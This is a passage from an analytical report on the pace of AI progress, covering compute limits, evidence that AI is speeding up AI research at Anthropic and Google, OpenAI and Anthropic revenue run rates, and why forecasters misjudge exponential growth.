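| Spending on chips stops growing | 1.49 | 3 | 4.5 | 5.6 |
| As fast as chip sales, but methods progress at twice the rate | 2.5 | 9 | 22.5 | 2.7 |

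Every limit in the table slows growth without ending it. The last row shows why research speed matters so much. Doubling the growth rate of methods would more than make up for training compute growing only as fast as chip sales.

The rate at which methods improve is quite uncertain, however, ranging from two- to sixfold a year. It also depends partly on compute. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations used in two leading models. The compute needed to develop those that took significant resources doubled each year. Chip sales now grow faster than that. If spending stopped rising, sales would grow only 1.49-fold a year, and researchers could eventually run short of compute for their experiments.

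### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The most detailed outside evidence is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

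The main public evidence is the 1.9-fold speed-up in Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The 95% interval for this estimate is 1.5 to 2.8, but other ways of analysing the data give values from 1.1 to 2.9. With all developers' models included, the speed-up is 1.4-fold. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may be too low, which would exaggerate its speed-up, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

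It also matters whether progress has accelerated or jumped once and then continued at its old rate. Mowshowitz notes that public models alone could fit a single jump with Claude Mythos. When Anthropic's unreleased models are included, the rate of progress appears to have increased.

Anthropic's August report publicly described a large gain in research speed from AI, but less than a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR, which took no payment, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of that report. Anthropic's public claim was more cautious, and outsiders can't fully check METR's figure because of Anthropic's redactions, which the company described to METR as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

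METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the speed-up.

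If so, AI must be helping researchers a great deal. Cotra (2026) calculates how much in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. If compute and methods had contributed equally to progress, and compute kept growing at its old rate, methods would have to progress three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better methods takes both research labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, tripling the pace through labour alone takes nine times as much labour, because the pace rises only with the square root of labour.

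Cotra puts the increase in labour at four- to ninefold at the start of the speed-up. She raises this to about tenfold today because researchers find the easy ideas first and later ones take more work. Anthropic staff informally report a 12-fold gain.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that engineers produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, but says this almost certainly overstates their productivity gain.

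An explanation from Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, would narrow the gap. If AI makes researchers more productive, the company has good reason to give them more compute for experiments as well. In his model, the pace of progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If both inputs triple, the pace triples, so researchers need to become only three times as productive rather than nine. Labour then accounts for 55% of the speed-up, which reduces AI's share from METR's 80% to 44%.

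Tadepalli's figure is also uncertain because it assumes that Anthropic increased research compute in proportion to AI's help, and that the extra compute didn't become much more expensive. The second assumption is doubtful because chips are so scarce. If he is right, though, the speed-up depends partly on chip supply and would weaken as the leading companies run out of room to increase their share.

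### Could the speed-up feed on itself?

AI that helps researchers build better AI could in principle make growth super-exponential, meaning that the growth rate itself keeps rising. For that to happen, AI's help has to grow faster than the difficulty of the research. If AI made researchers ten times as productive and then stopped improving their work, progress would speed up for a while and slow again as new ideas became harder to find. Even staying at the faster rate would require a steadily growing contribution from AI.

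Cotra thinks that this could happen, and that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. One year of faster progress at one company is too little evidence to tell a lasting feedback loop from a temporary boost.

Google's evidence is mixed. Its October 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon found no significant end-to-end acceleration. Decrypt reported that month that Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. It also reported that AI wrote most of Google's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Google attributed Argon's above-trend score to more compute and investment.

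In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent progress and faster releases, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Qué!'s *Google lo admite* (2026) also lists Google's own chips and an investment of 205 billion in AI among the sources of the improvement.

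The two statements may be compatible. AI can do much of the work without speeding up progress, for example if it only makes up for research getting harder. A company can also release models more often without improving them faster. The October report deserves more weight because it rests on measurements, but it was several weeks old when Kavukcuoglu spoke, and things could have changed by then.

### Which observations would show a change?

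Each limit, and the feedback from AI research, should leave a different trace:

| Limit or feedback | What would show it taking hold |
|---|---|
| Run length | Training runs level off at around nine months, even as clusters keep growing |
| Share of chips | The leading companies' computing power grows no faster than the world's |
| Chip supply | Rental prices keep rising while growth in chip sales slows |
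| Electricity and construction | Large sites take well over 2.1 years to build, or finished chips wait for power |
| Capital | Spending levels off, and the computing power sold grows only about 1.5-fold a year |
| AI speeding up research | Capability rises faster at several companies, without faster growth in compute or staff |

A general speed-up could be visible in the Epoch Capabilities Index within a year. The index's trend line stood at 164.5 in August 2026 and was rising 14 points a year, so it should reach about 178 a year later. At 1.4 times that rate, it would reach 184. Record-setting models have rarely been more than 2 points from the line, so a gap of almost 6 points should be noticeable.

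The index can't show the cause. To find it, outsiders need data from inside the companies. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing what share of AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company allocates its compute. A regular record of compute allocation would help settle the dispute between METR (80%) and Tadepalli (44%), because it would show whether research compute began to grow faster when progress did.

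## How fast has AI revenue grown, and how wrong were the forecasts?

AI revenue has grown about fourfold a year. OpenAI and Anthropic, which have most of the market for leading models, had combined revenue of about $2 billion a year at the start of 2024 and about $130 billion a year by the autumn of 2026. Even people who expected rapid progress in AI forecast far too little revenue for 2025. A forecaster who extended Anthropic's earlier trend to July 2026 would have predicted little more than half its actual revenue. Extending the surge up to July would then have given almost twice the actual revenue for October.

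### Run rates and booked revenue

Most published figures for AI revenue are run rates, which scale recent revenue up to a full year. Anthropic multiplies its usage fees from the past 28 days by 13 and adds 12 times a month's subscription fees, according to *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (Ehsan, 2026). OpenAI similarly combines current subscriptions with a projection of a year's usage, according to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026), but it has declined to explain its method.

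A fast-growing company's run rate is much higher than its revenue over the past year. If revenue grows tenfold a year at a steady rate, the company's revenue for a year is 39% of its run rate at the end of that year ((1 − 1/10) / ln 10 ≈ 0.39).

| Date | OpenAI run rate ($bn) | Anthropic run rate ($bn) |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2023 | 1.3 | 0.1 |
| End of 2024 | 5.5 | 0.9 |
| August 2025 | 13 | |
| End of 2025 | about 21 (calculated) | 9 |
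| February 2026 | | 14 |
| May 2026 | | 47 |
| End of June 2026 | about 28 (calculated) | |
| End of July to August 2026 | over 40 | 65 |
| End of September 2026 | about 50 | about 71 (calculated) |
| End of October 2026 | | 81 (filed) |
| End of November 2026 | about 50 | |

Only the $81 billion figure comes from a filing, which Anthropic made with the US securities regulator before it sold shares to the public in November. Most of the others come from company statements and press reports. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) collects several of them. The February figure comes from Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* and the May figure from Fortune (2026). OpenAI's figure for the end of 2025 is the two companies' combined $30 billion minus Anthropic's $9 billion. Its June figure is worked back from the 77% growth OpenAI told investors it had achieved in the third quarter.

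Booked revenue, the amount a company records in its accounts, can be used to check the run rates. Anthropic's figures below come from its filings. OpenAI is still private, so its third-quarter figure comes from The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*, which also reported growth of nearly 50% from the previous quarter.

| Quarter | Anthropic, booked ($bn) | OpenAI, reported ($bn) |
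|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 1.4 | |
| Q1 2026 | 4.7 | |
| Q2 2026 | 11.6 | about 7 |
| Q3 2026 | 17.0 | 10 |

Anthropic's reported run rates are consistent with its quarterly revenue. Four times its second-quarter revenue is $46 billion, and the reported run rate in the middle of that quarter was $47 billion. Four times its third-quarter revenue is $68 billion, which falls between the run rates for the end of July and the end of September. Anthropic warns in the filing that run-rate revenue is neither a forecast nor a substitute for booked revenue, and that nobody outside the company has verified it (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026). It also estimates that 5% to 7% of this year's revenue came from customers it later found were violating its usage policies (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, 2026).

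### Does OpenAI earn $50 billion or $70 billion a year?

Reports of OpenAI's run rate this autumn differ by about $20 billion. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* on 29 September that it was nearing $70 billion. Nine days later, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had told investors its run rate was approaching $50 billion, and technology shares fell.

The difference seems to be mostly due to accounting. When a customer buys access to a model through a partner such as a cloud company, the model's developer can count the full price (gross revenue) or only its share (net revenue). *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower* (Wheatley, 2026) cites a person familiar with OpenAI's finances, who said that the higher figure, $68 billion, was gross and the lower one net. OpenAI had used the gross figure to allow comparison with Anthropic.

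Some coverage described the news as a cut. *AI Bubble Teetering on the Brink* (Wilkins, 2026) said OpenAI had taken $20 billion off its expected revenue for 2026. KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*, based on Reuters reporting, called the figure a drop from what the company had signalled earlier. The accounting explanation comes from an anonymous source, but it is more convincing because You and Bye had described the same difference between the two companies' accounts in August, before the news broke. OpenAI also still expected a run rate of $70 billion by the end of the year, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’* (Dina, 2026).

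OpenAI did then fall about 20% short of its internal expectations, ending November at about $50 billion, the same as two months earlier, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. The reports are consistent, since steady growth from $50 billion at the end of September to $70 billion at the end of December would have put OpenAI at 50 × 1.4^(2/3), or $63 billion, at the end of November, and the actual figure is 20% below that.

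The best current estimate of OpenAI's revenue is $50 billion net. Anthropic reports gross revenue, which at the end of September was 40% ahead of OpenAI's net figure but about level with its gross one. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If those companies kept a fifth of those sales, Anthropic's $81 billion would be about $73 billion net.

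### Was the growth exponential?

The annual figures look close to exponential. You and Bye put the two companies' combined growth at 3.1-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. Adding Anthropic's October figure to OpenAI's November one gives $131 billion, 4.4 times the level at the end of 2025, with at least a month of the year still to go. (The sum mixes gross and net revenue, as do the earlier totals.)

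The monthly figures show that growth slowed after August. From January to August, combined revenue rose from $30 billion to $105 billion, a pace of about 7.5-fold a year. Since then, it has grown at a pace of 2.4-fold to 2.9-fold a year, depending on the exact date of the August figure. OpenAI's growth was especially uneven. Its run rate rose by about a third in the first half of 2026, by 77% in the third quarter, and hardly at all in October and November.

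You and Bye suggested that revenue may have surged because programming agents became good enough for many more customers to pay for them around the time of Claude Opus 4.5, in November 2025. They compared this with the launch of ChatGPT, when OpenAI went from $28 million in revenue in 2022 to a run rate of $1 billion in 2023, then slowed to threefold growth in 2024. They thought growth from programming agents might also slow quickly, and noted that it already seemed to be slowing within 2026. On this view, revenue follows stacked S-curves, as capability may, with a new curve each time models become useful for another kind of work.

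Combined revenue can't keep growing at close to its recent rate for long. You and Bye calculate that if it tripled every year, it would match the size of today's world economy in about six years. They don't consider that a reasonable forecast, but the calculation implies that growth must slow within six years unless AI transforms the whole economy.

### What the sceptics of 2023 and 2024 argued

David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, asked in *AI's $200B Question* (2023) where the money to pay for AI chips would come from. Nvidia was on course to sell $50 billion of chips a year. Cahn doubled that to cover the cost of running the chips in data centres, then doubled it again so that the businesses using them could earn a 50% margin. Each year's chips would therefore need to bring in $200 billion over their lifetime. Even with generous guesses about what the large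 technology companies would earn from AI, he estimated a shortfall of $125 billion. By the time of *AI's $600B Question* (2024), Nvidia's expected sales had risen to $150 billion a year, and the same calculation gave a requirement of $600 billion and a shortfall of $500 billion.

Cahn was calculating how much revenue the industry needed, not predicting how much it would get. OpenAI's run rate was $3.4 billion when he published the second essay, so revenue did fall short of what was needed. It has since grown far more than that figure suggested. You and Bye cite an estimate by the research firm Exponential View that the whole generative AI market is approaching $200 billion a year, which is as much as Cahn thought the chips bought in 2023 had to earn in their lifetime. But companies now buy many more chips, so meeting his old target doesn't show that today's spending will pay off.

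Jim Covello, Goldman Sachs's head of global equity research, made a related case in *Gen AI: Too Much Spend, Too Little Benefit?* (June 2024). He argued that AI would have to solve very valuable problems to repay about $1 trillion of planned investment, and that nobody had yet found a use that was both transformative and cost-effective. He thought investors might lose enthusiasm if important uses did not become clearer within 12 to 18 months. In December 2025, at the end of that period, OpenAI's revenue run rate was about six times what it had been when he spoke. Customers had clearly found uses they would pay for, but revenue alone doesn't show that AI companies profit from them.

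The Goldman report was less one-sided than its title. In it, the bank's own economist Joseph Briggs estimated that AI would raise US productivity by 9% over a decade, while the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated about 0.5%. Two years of revenue figures aren't enough to tell which estimate is closer.

### The AI Digest survey

Neither Cahn nor Covello gave a figure for future revenue that could be checked. AI Digest, a website about AI trends, asked for one in a survey. Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, 421 people forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025. They were not typical of the public. According to Epoch AI, which helped analyse the results, 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI, and half expected machines to be better and cheaper than human workers at every task by 2030.

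| Question | Level around the time of the survey | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 41% |
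| Combined run rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |

The benchmark forecasts were mostly good, but revenue was almost twice the median forecast. If the forecasters had been carried away by hype, we would expect them to have overestimated how much customers would pay.

Part of the error came from an outdated starting point. The survey told respondents that the three companies' run rate was $4.7 billion, but the figure for OpenAI dated from August 2024. By the end of that year, OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached about $6.4 billion. The median respondent therefore expected growth of 16 / 4.7 = 3.4-fold, and the true growth was 30.4 / 6.4 = 4.8-fold. The error can be split into two factors:

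30.4 / 16 = (6.4 / 4.7) × (4.75 / 3.40) = 1.36 × 1.40

The outdated starting figure and the underestimated growth rate contributed about equally to the forecast error. Epoch AI puts more weight on the growth rate, because many respondents wrote that they expected revenue to double or triple. Even tripling from the correct starting point would have given only $19 billion.

Some respondents may also have forecast total revenue for 2025 rather than the year-end run rate. Epoch AI doubts that this explains much of the error. Of the 33 people who explained their revenue forecasts, nine clearly meant the run rate and only two meant the full year's revenue. Anyone who multiplied the starting figure by an expected growth factor would also have given the same answer under either reading.

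The contrast with the benchmarks is also weaker than it looks, because most benchmark scores are capped at 100%, which limits how wrong a forecast can be, while revenue has no cap. Measured by the odds of success, the Cybench forecast was off by a factor of 2.8 and the OSWorld forecast by 1.8, while the revenue forecast was off by a factor of 1.9. The benchmark errors did partly cancel out, since respondents overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified.

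Respondents also had new information to help them with the mathematics question, because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open and the best FrontierMath score jumped from 2% to 24%. The median forecast among people who answered before the announcement was below 24%, so the progress they expected over a year happened within weeks. No comparable news about revenue came out before the survey closed.

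Ajeya Cotra, whose time-horizon predictions came up earlier, placed third in the survey and made the same kind of mistake. She overestimated progress on most of the benchmarks but forecast a run rate of only about $17 billion. She later noticed that she had misread the question as asking about total revenue, which did turn out to be close to $17 billion. That match was a coincidence, because she had reached her figure by roughly tripling the starting run rate.

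### Forecasts for 2026

In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast was that the three companies would have a combined run rate of $110 billion in December, with a 60% chance of it being between $60 billion and $300 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic alone have already reached about $131 billion, so her median will probably be somewhat too low, but it was a good forecast for such a volatile quantity. She described it as roughly fivefold growth, although $110 billion is only 3.6 times the $30.5 billion she started from.

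Early in 2026, Epoch AI fitted exponential curves to OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue run rates, starting from when each first passed $1 billion. OpenAI's had grown 3.4-fold a year (90% interval 3.3 to 3.6) and Anthropic's tenfold (8 to 12). Both curves fitted closely, with R² of 0.99 and 0.98. Both companies expected slower growth. Investor reports suggested that OpenAI was budgeting for about 2.2-fold growth in 2026 and that Anthropic projected fourfold growth or less.

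| Forecast | Yearly growth factor | Implied run rate at the end of 2026 ($bn) | Latest figure ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's budget | 2.2 | 46 | 50 (November) |
| OpenAI, Epoch AI's trend | 3.4 | 71 | 50 (November) |
| Anthropic's projection | 4 or less | 36 or less | 81 (October) |
| Anthropic, Epoch AI's trend | 10 | 90 | 81 (October) |

The table assumes that the companies' growth factors apply to their run rates. If they do, OpenAI's cautious budget has been much more accurate than its trend, while Anthropic's own projection was too low by more than half and its trend predicted revenue well. Both trends fitted past data almost equally well, so their fit did not show which would continue.

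Anthropic's management foresaw the company's rise better than its projection suggests. In December 2025, chief executive Dario Amodei told Fortune that Anthropic's revenue might well pass OpenAI's within a year. Epoch AI's trend lines for the two companies cross in August 2026, at about $43 billion. Anthropic probably passed OpenAI around the end of March, at well under $30 billion. Its run rate had by then more than tripled from $9 billion, and You and Bye put the two companies' combined run rate at about $55 billion.

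Forecasts made a few weeks ahead were much more accurate. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street* reported on 1 June that Anthropic projected revenue of $10.9 billion for the second quarter. Anthropic booked $11.6 billion, 6% more than projected. Two months of the quarter were already over, so most of that revenue was no longer uncertain.

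### A surge and then a slowdown

Forecasters can also go wrong by reacting to the latest data. When Epoch AI fitted Anthropic's revenue with a trend that could change slope once, the best fit put the change in July 2025, after which revenue grew only sevenfold a year. A statistical test favoured this version over a single exponential by 7 to 1, even after a penalty for its extra flexibility. Epoch AI called this weak evidence and kept tenfold a year as its main estimate.

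Anthropic's run rate was $9 billion at the end of 2025. By the end of July 2026, seven months later, it would have reached $34 billion at tenfold annual growth (a factor of 10^(7/12) = 3.8) or $28 billion at sevenfold growth (7^(7/12) = 3.1). It reportedly reached $65 billion. A forecast based on the sevenfold rate, which treated the apparent slowdown as real, would have been too low by a factor of 2.3, and one based on the tenfold rate by a factor of 1.9.

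The rise from $9 billion to $65 billion in seven months is a factor of 7.2, or about 30-fold growth a year (7.2^(12/7)). Extrapolating from that rate would have led to a forecast of about $150 billion by the end of October (65 × 30^(3/12)). The figure in Anthropic's filing is $81 billion, so the forecast would have been too high by a factor of almost 1.9. The forecast from the old trend had been too low by about the same factor.

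| Extrapolation | Date | Predicted ($bn) | Actual ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sevenfold a year from $9bn | End of July | 28 | 65 |
| Tenfold a year from $9bn | End of July | 34 | 65 |
| Thirtyfold a year from $65bn | End of October | about 150 | 81 |
| Tenfold a year from $9bn | End of October | 61 | 81 |
| Sevenfold a year from $9bn | End of October | 46 | 81 |

By October, the original tenfold trend was again the closest of the three, though still about a quarter too low. A forecaster who had stuck with it all year, through the apparent slowdown and the surge, would have done best. Anthropic's revenue would need to grow another 11% in the last two months of 2026 to finish the year on that trend.

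These figures may rest on different definitions, because the $9 billion and $65 billion come from reports, the $81 billion comes from a filing, and companies sometimes change what they count. Anthropic's formula seems to have stayed the same since at least May, when Willison (2026) quoted a Reuters Breakingviews columnist giving the same multiples of 13 and 12. It is less clear how the company calculated its end-of-2025 figure.

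Growth also slowed in booked revenue, which follows standard accounting rules. Booked revenue grew 2.5-fold from the first quarter to the second and 1.5-fold from the second to the third, equivalent to 37-fold and 4.6-fold growth a year. So different definitions of the run rate can't explain most of the slowdown.

It is still uncertain how much growth has slowed. Anthropic's run rate grew at an annual pace of 2.4-fold from the end of July to the end of October, but the pace was about 1.7-fold in August and September and nearly fivefold in October, when the run rate jumped by $10 billion. One month of heavy usage can move the figure a lot because Anthropic multiplies that month's usage revenue by 13. The company warns investors that its run-rate growth will slow, possibly sharply.

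### Forecasts of costs

OpenAI and Anthropic were also too optimistic about their gross margins, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing a product. For AI companies, these are mainly the costs of running models for customers. The Information reported that OpenAI's gross margin fell from 40% in 2024 to 33% in 2025, though the company had forecast 46%. Anthropic expected 40% for 2025, below its earlier goal of 50%. That would still be up from minus 94% in 2024, when it spent $1.94 to deliver each dollar of sales.

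These misses were smaller than the errors in revenue, but they lead to larger percentage errors in gross profit. OpenAI had planned to spend 54 cents of each dollar of revenue and actually spent 67 cents, or 24% more. Anthropic's expected costs were 60 cents instead of 50, or 20% more. The Information attributes OpenAI's miss to cloud server costs, which rose faster than its revenue. A forecaster who had predicted OpenAI's 2025 revenue exactly but used the company's own margin forecast would still have overestimated its gross profit by about 40%.

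## Why do forecasters misjudge fast growth, before and after a surprise?

People who extend an exponential series by intuition usually guess far too low. A forecaster with a spreadsheet can avoid that mistake but still has to estimate the growth rate and, after a surprising result, decide whether the rate has changed. In 2021 and 2022, forecasters greatly underestimated how fast AI would improve on tests. Of the forecasts for 2025 and 2026, some have been too high and others too low.

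### Exponential growth bias

In 1975, the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people an index of air pollution for five consecutive years: 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148. They asked them to guess intuitively what the index would be five years later. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so the right answer is about 22,000. Teichman and Zamir (2022), in *Exponential Growth Bias and the Law*, report that 90% of participants guessed less than half that number, and two-thirds guessed less than a tenth of it.

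The guesses followed a simple pattern. If the true yearly growth factor is e^b, people behave as if it were

α · e^(βb)

Here β is the share of the growth rate that forecasters take into account, and α reflects their general willingness to name large numbers. Both would be 1 for an accurate forecaster. In *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, Timmers and Wagenaar report that for most people β was about 0.20 when they saw the numbers in a table and 0.04 when they saw a graph. With β at 0.20 and α at 1, the yearly factor in the pollution example drops from 2.7 to 1.22, and the guess is about 400. That is lower than the 613 they would get by adding the last year's increase of 93 five times.

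Timmers and Wagenaar found that people do much better with shrinking series than with growing ones, and about a quarter of their subjects extrapolated the shrinking series correctly. Zero limits how far off a guess can be, and the numbers shown have already fallen most of the way to it.

More data can make people's guesses about exponential growth worse. In *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, Wagenaar and Timmers showed 128 psychology students the same growth as a series of three, five or seven numbers. Students who saw seven numbers gave answers about a third as high as students who saw three. People probably judge growth by the gaps between neighbouring numbers, which are smaller when the same growth is split into more steps. If the same holds for AI, someone who tries every new model may sense less progress than someone who looks once a year,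 though nobody seems to have tested this.

The bias also affects how people handle money. In 1983, a US survey asked household heads to imagine buying $1,000 of furniture in 12 monthly instalments, and to say what they would pay in total and what interest rate that implied. *Fuzzy Math and Red Ink*, by Stango and Zinman, reports that the most common total was $1,200. That total implies an interest rate of about 35%, rather than the 20% it appears to, because the buyer repays part of the debt every month and on average owes only about half of it. Fewer than 1% of respondents gave a rate that matched their total, and almost all the others gave one that was too low. Stango and Zinman's *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (2009) found that more-biased households borrow more and save less, after allowing for many other differences between households.

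### Do training and expertise help?

Education reduces the bias but does not remove it. Among the most accurate households in the furniture survey, people with college degrees outnumbered those with no high-school education by three to one, and the ratio was reversed among the least accurate. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, tested 521 people and also found a smaller bias among those who knew more mathematics.

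Knowing that people underestimate exponential growth doesn't stop someone from doing it. *Intuition and exponential growth* (Schonger and Sele, 2021) describes a March 2020 experiment in which Swiss university students were told that a country had 974 cases of a disease, growing 26% a day, and estimated the number of cases 30 days later. The right answer is about a million, but the median guess was 15,000. Yet 83% of these students thought that most other participants had guessed too low.

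A second group heard that cases doubled every three days, which is the same growth rate. Their median guess was 256,000, a quarter of the true figure but 17 times the first group's guess. With slower growth, the group that heard a doubling time guessed slightly too high. A doubling time therefore gives a lay reader a much better sense of AI's growth than a yearly percentage does.

*Misperception of Exponential Growth* found that a calculator fixes the arithmetic but not a misunderstanding of how growth works, and that people strongly overestimate their own accuracy. Studies of logarithmic charts have had mixed results. The charts brought estimates close to the true values in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, but participants in *Is my visualization better than yours?* underestimated growth on an ordinary scale and overestimated it on a logarithmic one.

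Seeing a curve as a straight line can also make people guess too high. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, participants estimated the number of Covid-19 cases on each of the past five days. They guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two.

This bias probably accounts for only a small part of professional forecasters' errors about AI. People in the experiments saw the growth rate but failed to compound it. The AI Digest respondents compounded well enough when they forecast revenue, but they assumed too low a rate.

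### One surprise, three forecasts

A result well above the trend line may be measurement noise, a one-off jump (a level shift) or a lasting change in the growth rate (a slope change), and each calls for a different forecast.

Let S be the result divided by the value that the trend predicted, and let D be the time between the start of the faster growth and the result. The old forecast for a date h months after the result then needs multiplying by

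- 1, if the surprise was noise
- S, if it was a level shift
- S^(1 + h/D), if it was a slope change

Claude Opus 4.6 is a real example. METR measured a time horizon of 5.3 hours for Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which was released 73 days later. The trend of doubling every 196 days would have given 6.9 hours, so S was 1.74. The table shows what each reading implies if any change of slope began with Opus 4.5.

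| Reading of the surprise | February 2026 (hours) | November 2026 (hours) | November 2027 (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 6.9 | 19 | 70 |
| Level shift | 12 | 33 | 121 |
| Slope change | 12 | about 300 | about 17,000 |

A forecaster who mistakes noise for a level shift forecasts 1.74 times too high in every later month. Mistaking noise for a slope change makes the forecast 15 times too high by November 2026 and about 245 times too high a year later. METR's November figure of 27 hours falls between the first two rows, although it comes from a different set of tasks.

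A forecaster can treat a surprise as partly real and partly measurement error. If real departures from the trend have variance τ² on a logarithmic scale, and measurement errors have variance σ², the best estimate of the current level moves from the trend toward the measurement by a share τ²/(τ² + σ²) of the surprise. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon, 5.3 to 66 hours, implies a σ of about 0.64. If models typically depart from the trend by a factor of 1.5, τ is 0.41 and the share is 28%. The best estimate of the model's horizon would then have been about 8 hours, slightly above the trend.

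Even when the growth rate is known, random shocks spread outcomes more widely than people expect. Imagine a company whose revenue either triples or stays flat each year, with equal chances. After four years, its revenue grows 16-fold on average, but the most likely result is ninefold growth, and there is a one-in-sixteen chance of 81-fold growth. In laboratory experiments on this kind of growth, *Hidden skewness* (Ensthaler, Nottmeyer and colleagues, 2016) found that most participants expected too narrow a spread of outcomes and largely missed that the spread was lopsided.

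### The benchmark forecasts of 2021 and 2022

In August 2021, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt published the results of a contest he had commissioned to forecast the best AI scores on several benchmarks in June 2022. The best model at the time scored 6.9% on MATH, a set of competition math problems, and the forecasters expected 12.7% by the following June. They also expected scores to pass 50% by 2025, which Steinhardt found surprisingly fast.

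The best score reached 50.3% in June 2022, about three years earlier than forecast. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, the forecast was 57.1% and the result was 67.5%. But progress was slower than forecast on a test of whether image classifiers can withstand deliberately altered pictures, where the forecast was 70.4% and the result was 66.6%.

The MATH result shows how much a forecast depends on interpreting a surprise correctly. Forecasters had expected the odds of solving a problem to double, but the odds rose almost 14-fold. If the jump had been noise, the score a year later would have been about 22%. A level shift would have put it at about 67%, and a slope change at about 93%. The best score in mid-2023 was about 70%, so the jump was mostly a level shift. This makes sense in hindsight, because Google's Minerva, the model behind the 2022 record, used two changes that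 a developer can make only once. It had received extra training on mathematical text, and it answered each problem many times and kept the most common answer.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, took place mostly after that surprise. It brought together 89 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 80 experts. The institute later compared their forecasts with what had happened by mid-2025:

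| Outcome | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The median superforecaster expected AI to win the Olympiad gold in 2035 and the median expert expected it in 2030, but AI systems achieved it in July 2025. Expertise in AI helped here, and general forecasting skill did not make up for lacking it. Superforecasters usually do well by assuming that things will change slowly, but that habit may have hurt them on these questions. Participants also expected green hydrogen to get cheaper faster than it did, so they weren't pessimistic about all technology.

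### Forecasts that ran too fast

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025, describes AI taking over its own research within about two years. When the authors graded their predictions for 2025, they found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. Because the error is in the pace, the delay grows with time. Eight months after publication, reality was about three months behind the scenario. At the same pace, it would be more than eight months behind after two years.

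Progress in 2026 may have closed some of that gap. In the scenario, AI has doubled the speed of algorithmic progress at the fictional leading company by the end of 2026. METR estimates that the speed of Anthropic's progress has also roughly doubled. If that is right, at least one company was keeping up with the scenario on this measure, but the estimate is uncertain and Google found no comparable speed-up.

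Cotra also overcorrected. In January she forecast a 24-hour time horizon by the end of 2026. Seven weeks later, after Opus 4.6, she guessed that it would be over 100 hours. Going from 12 hours to 100 in that time would take a doubling every three and a half months, so she was in effect assuming both a higher starting point and faster growth.

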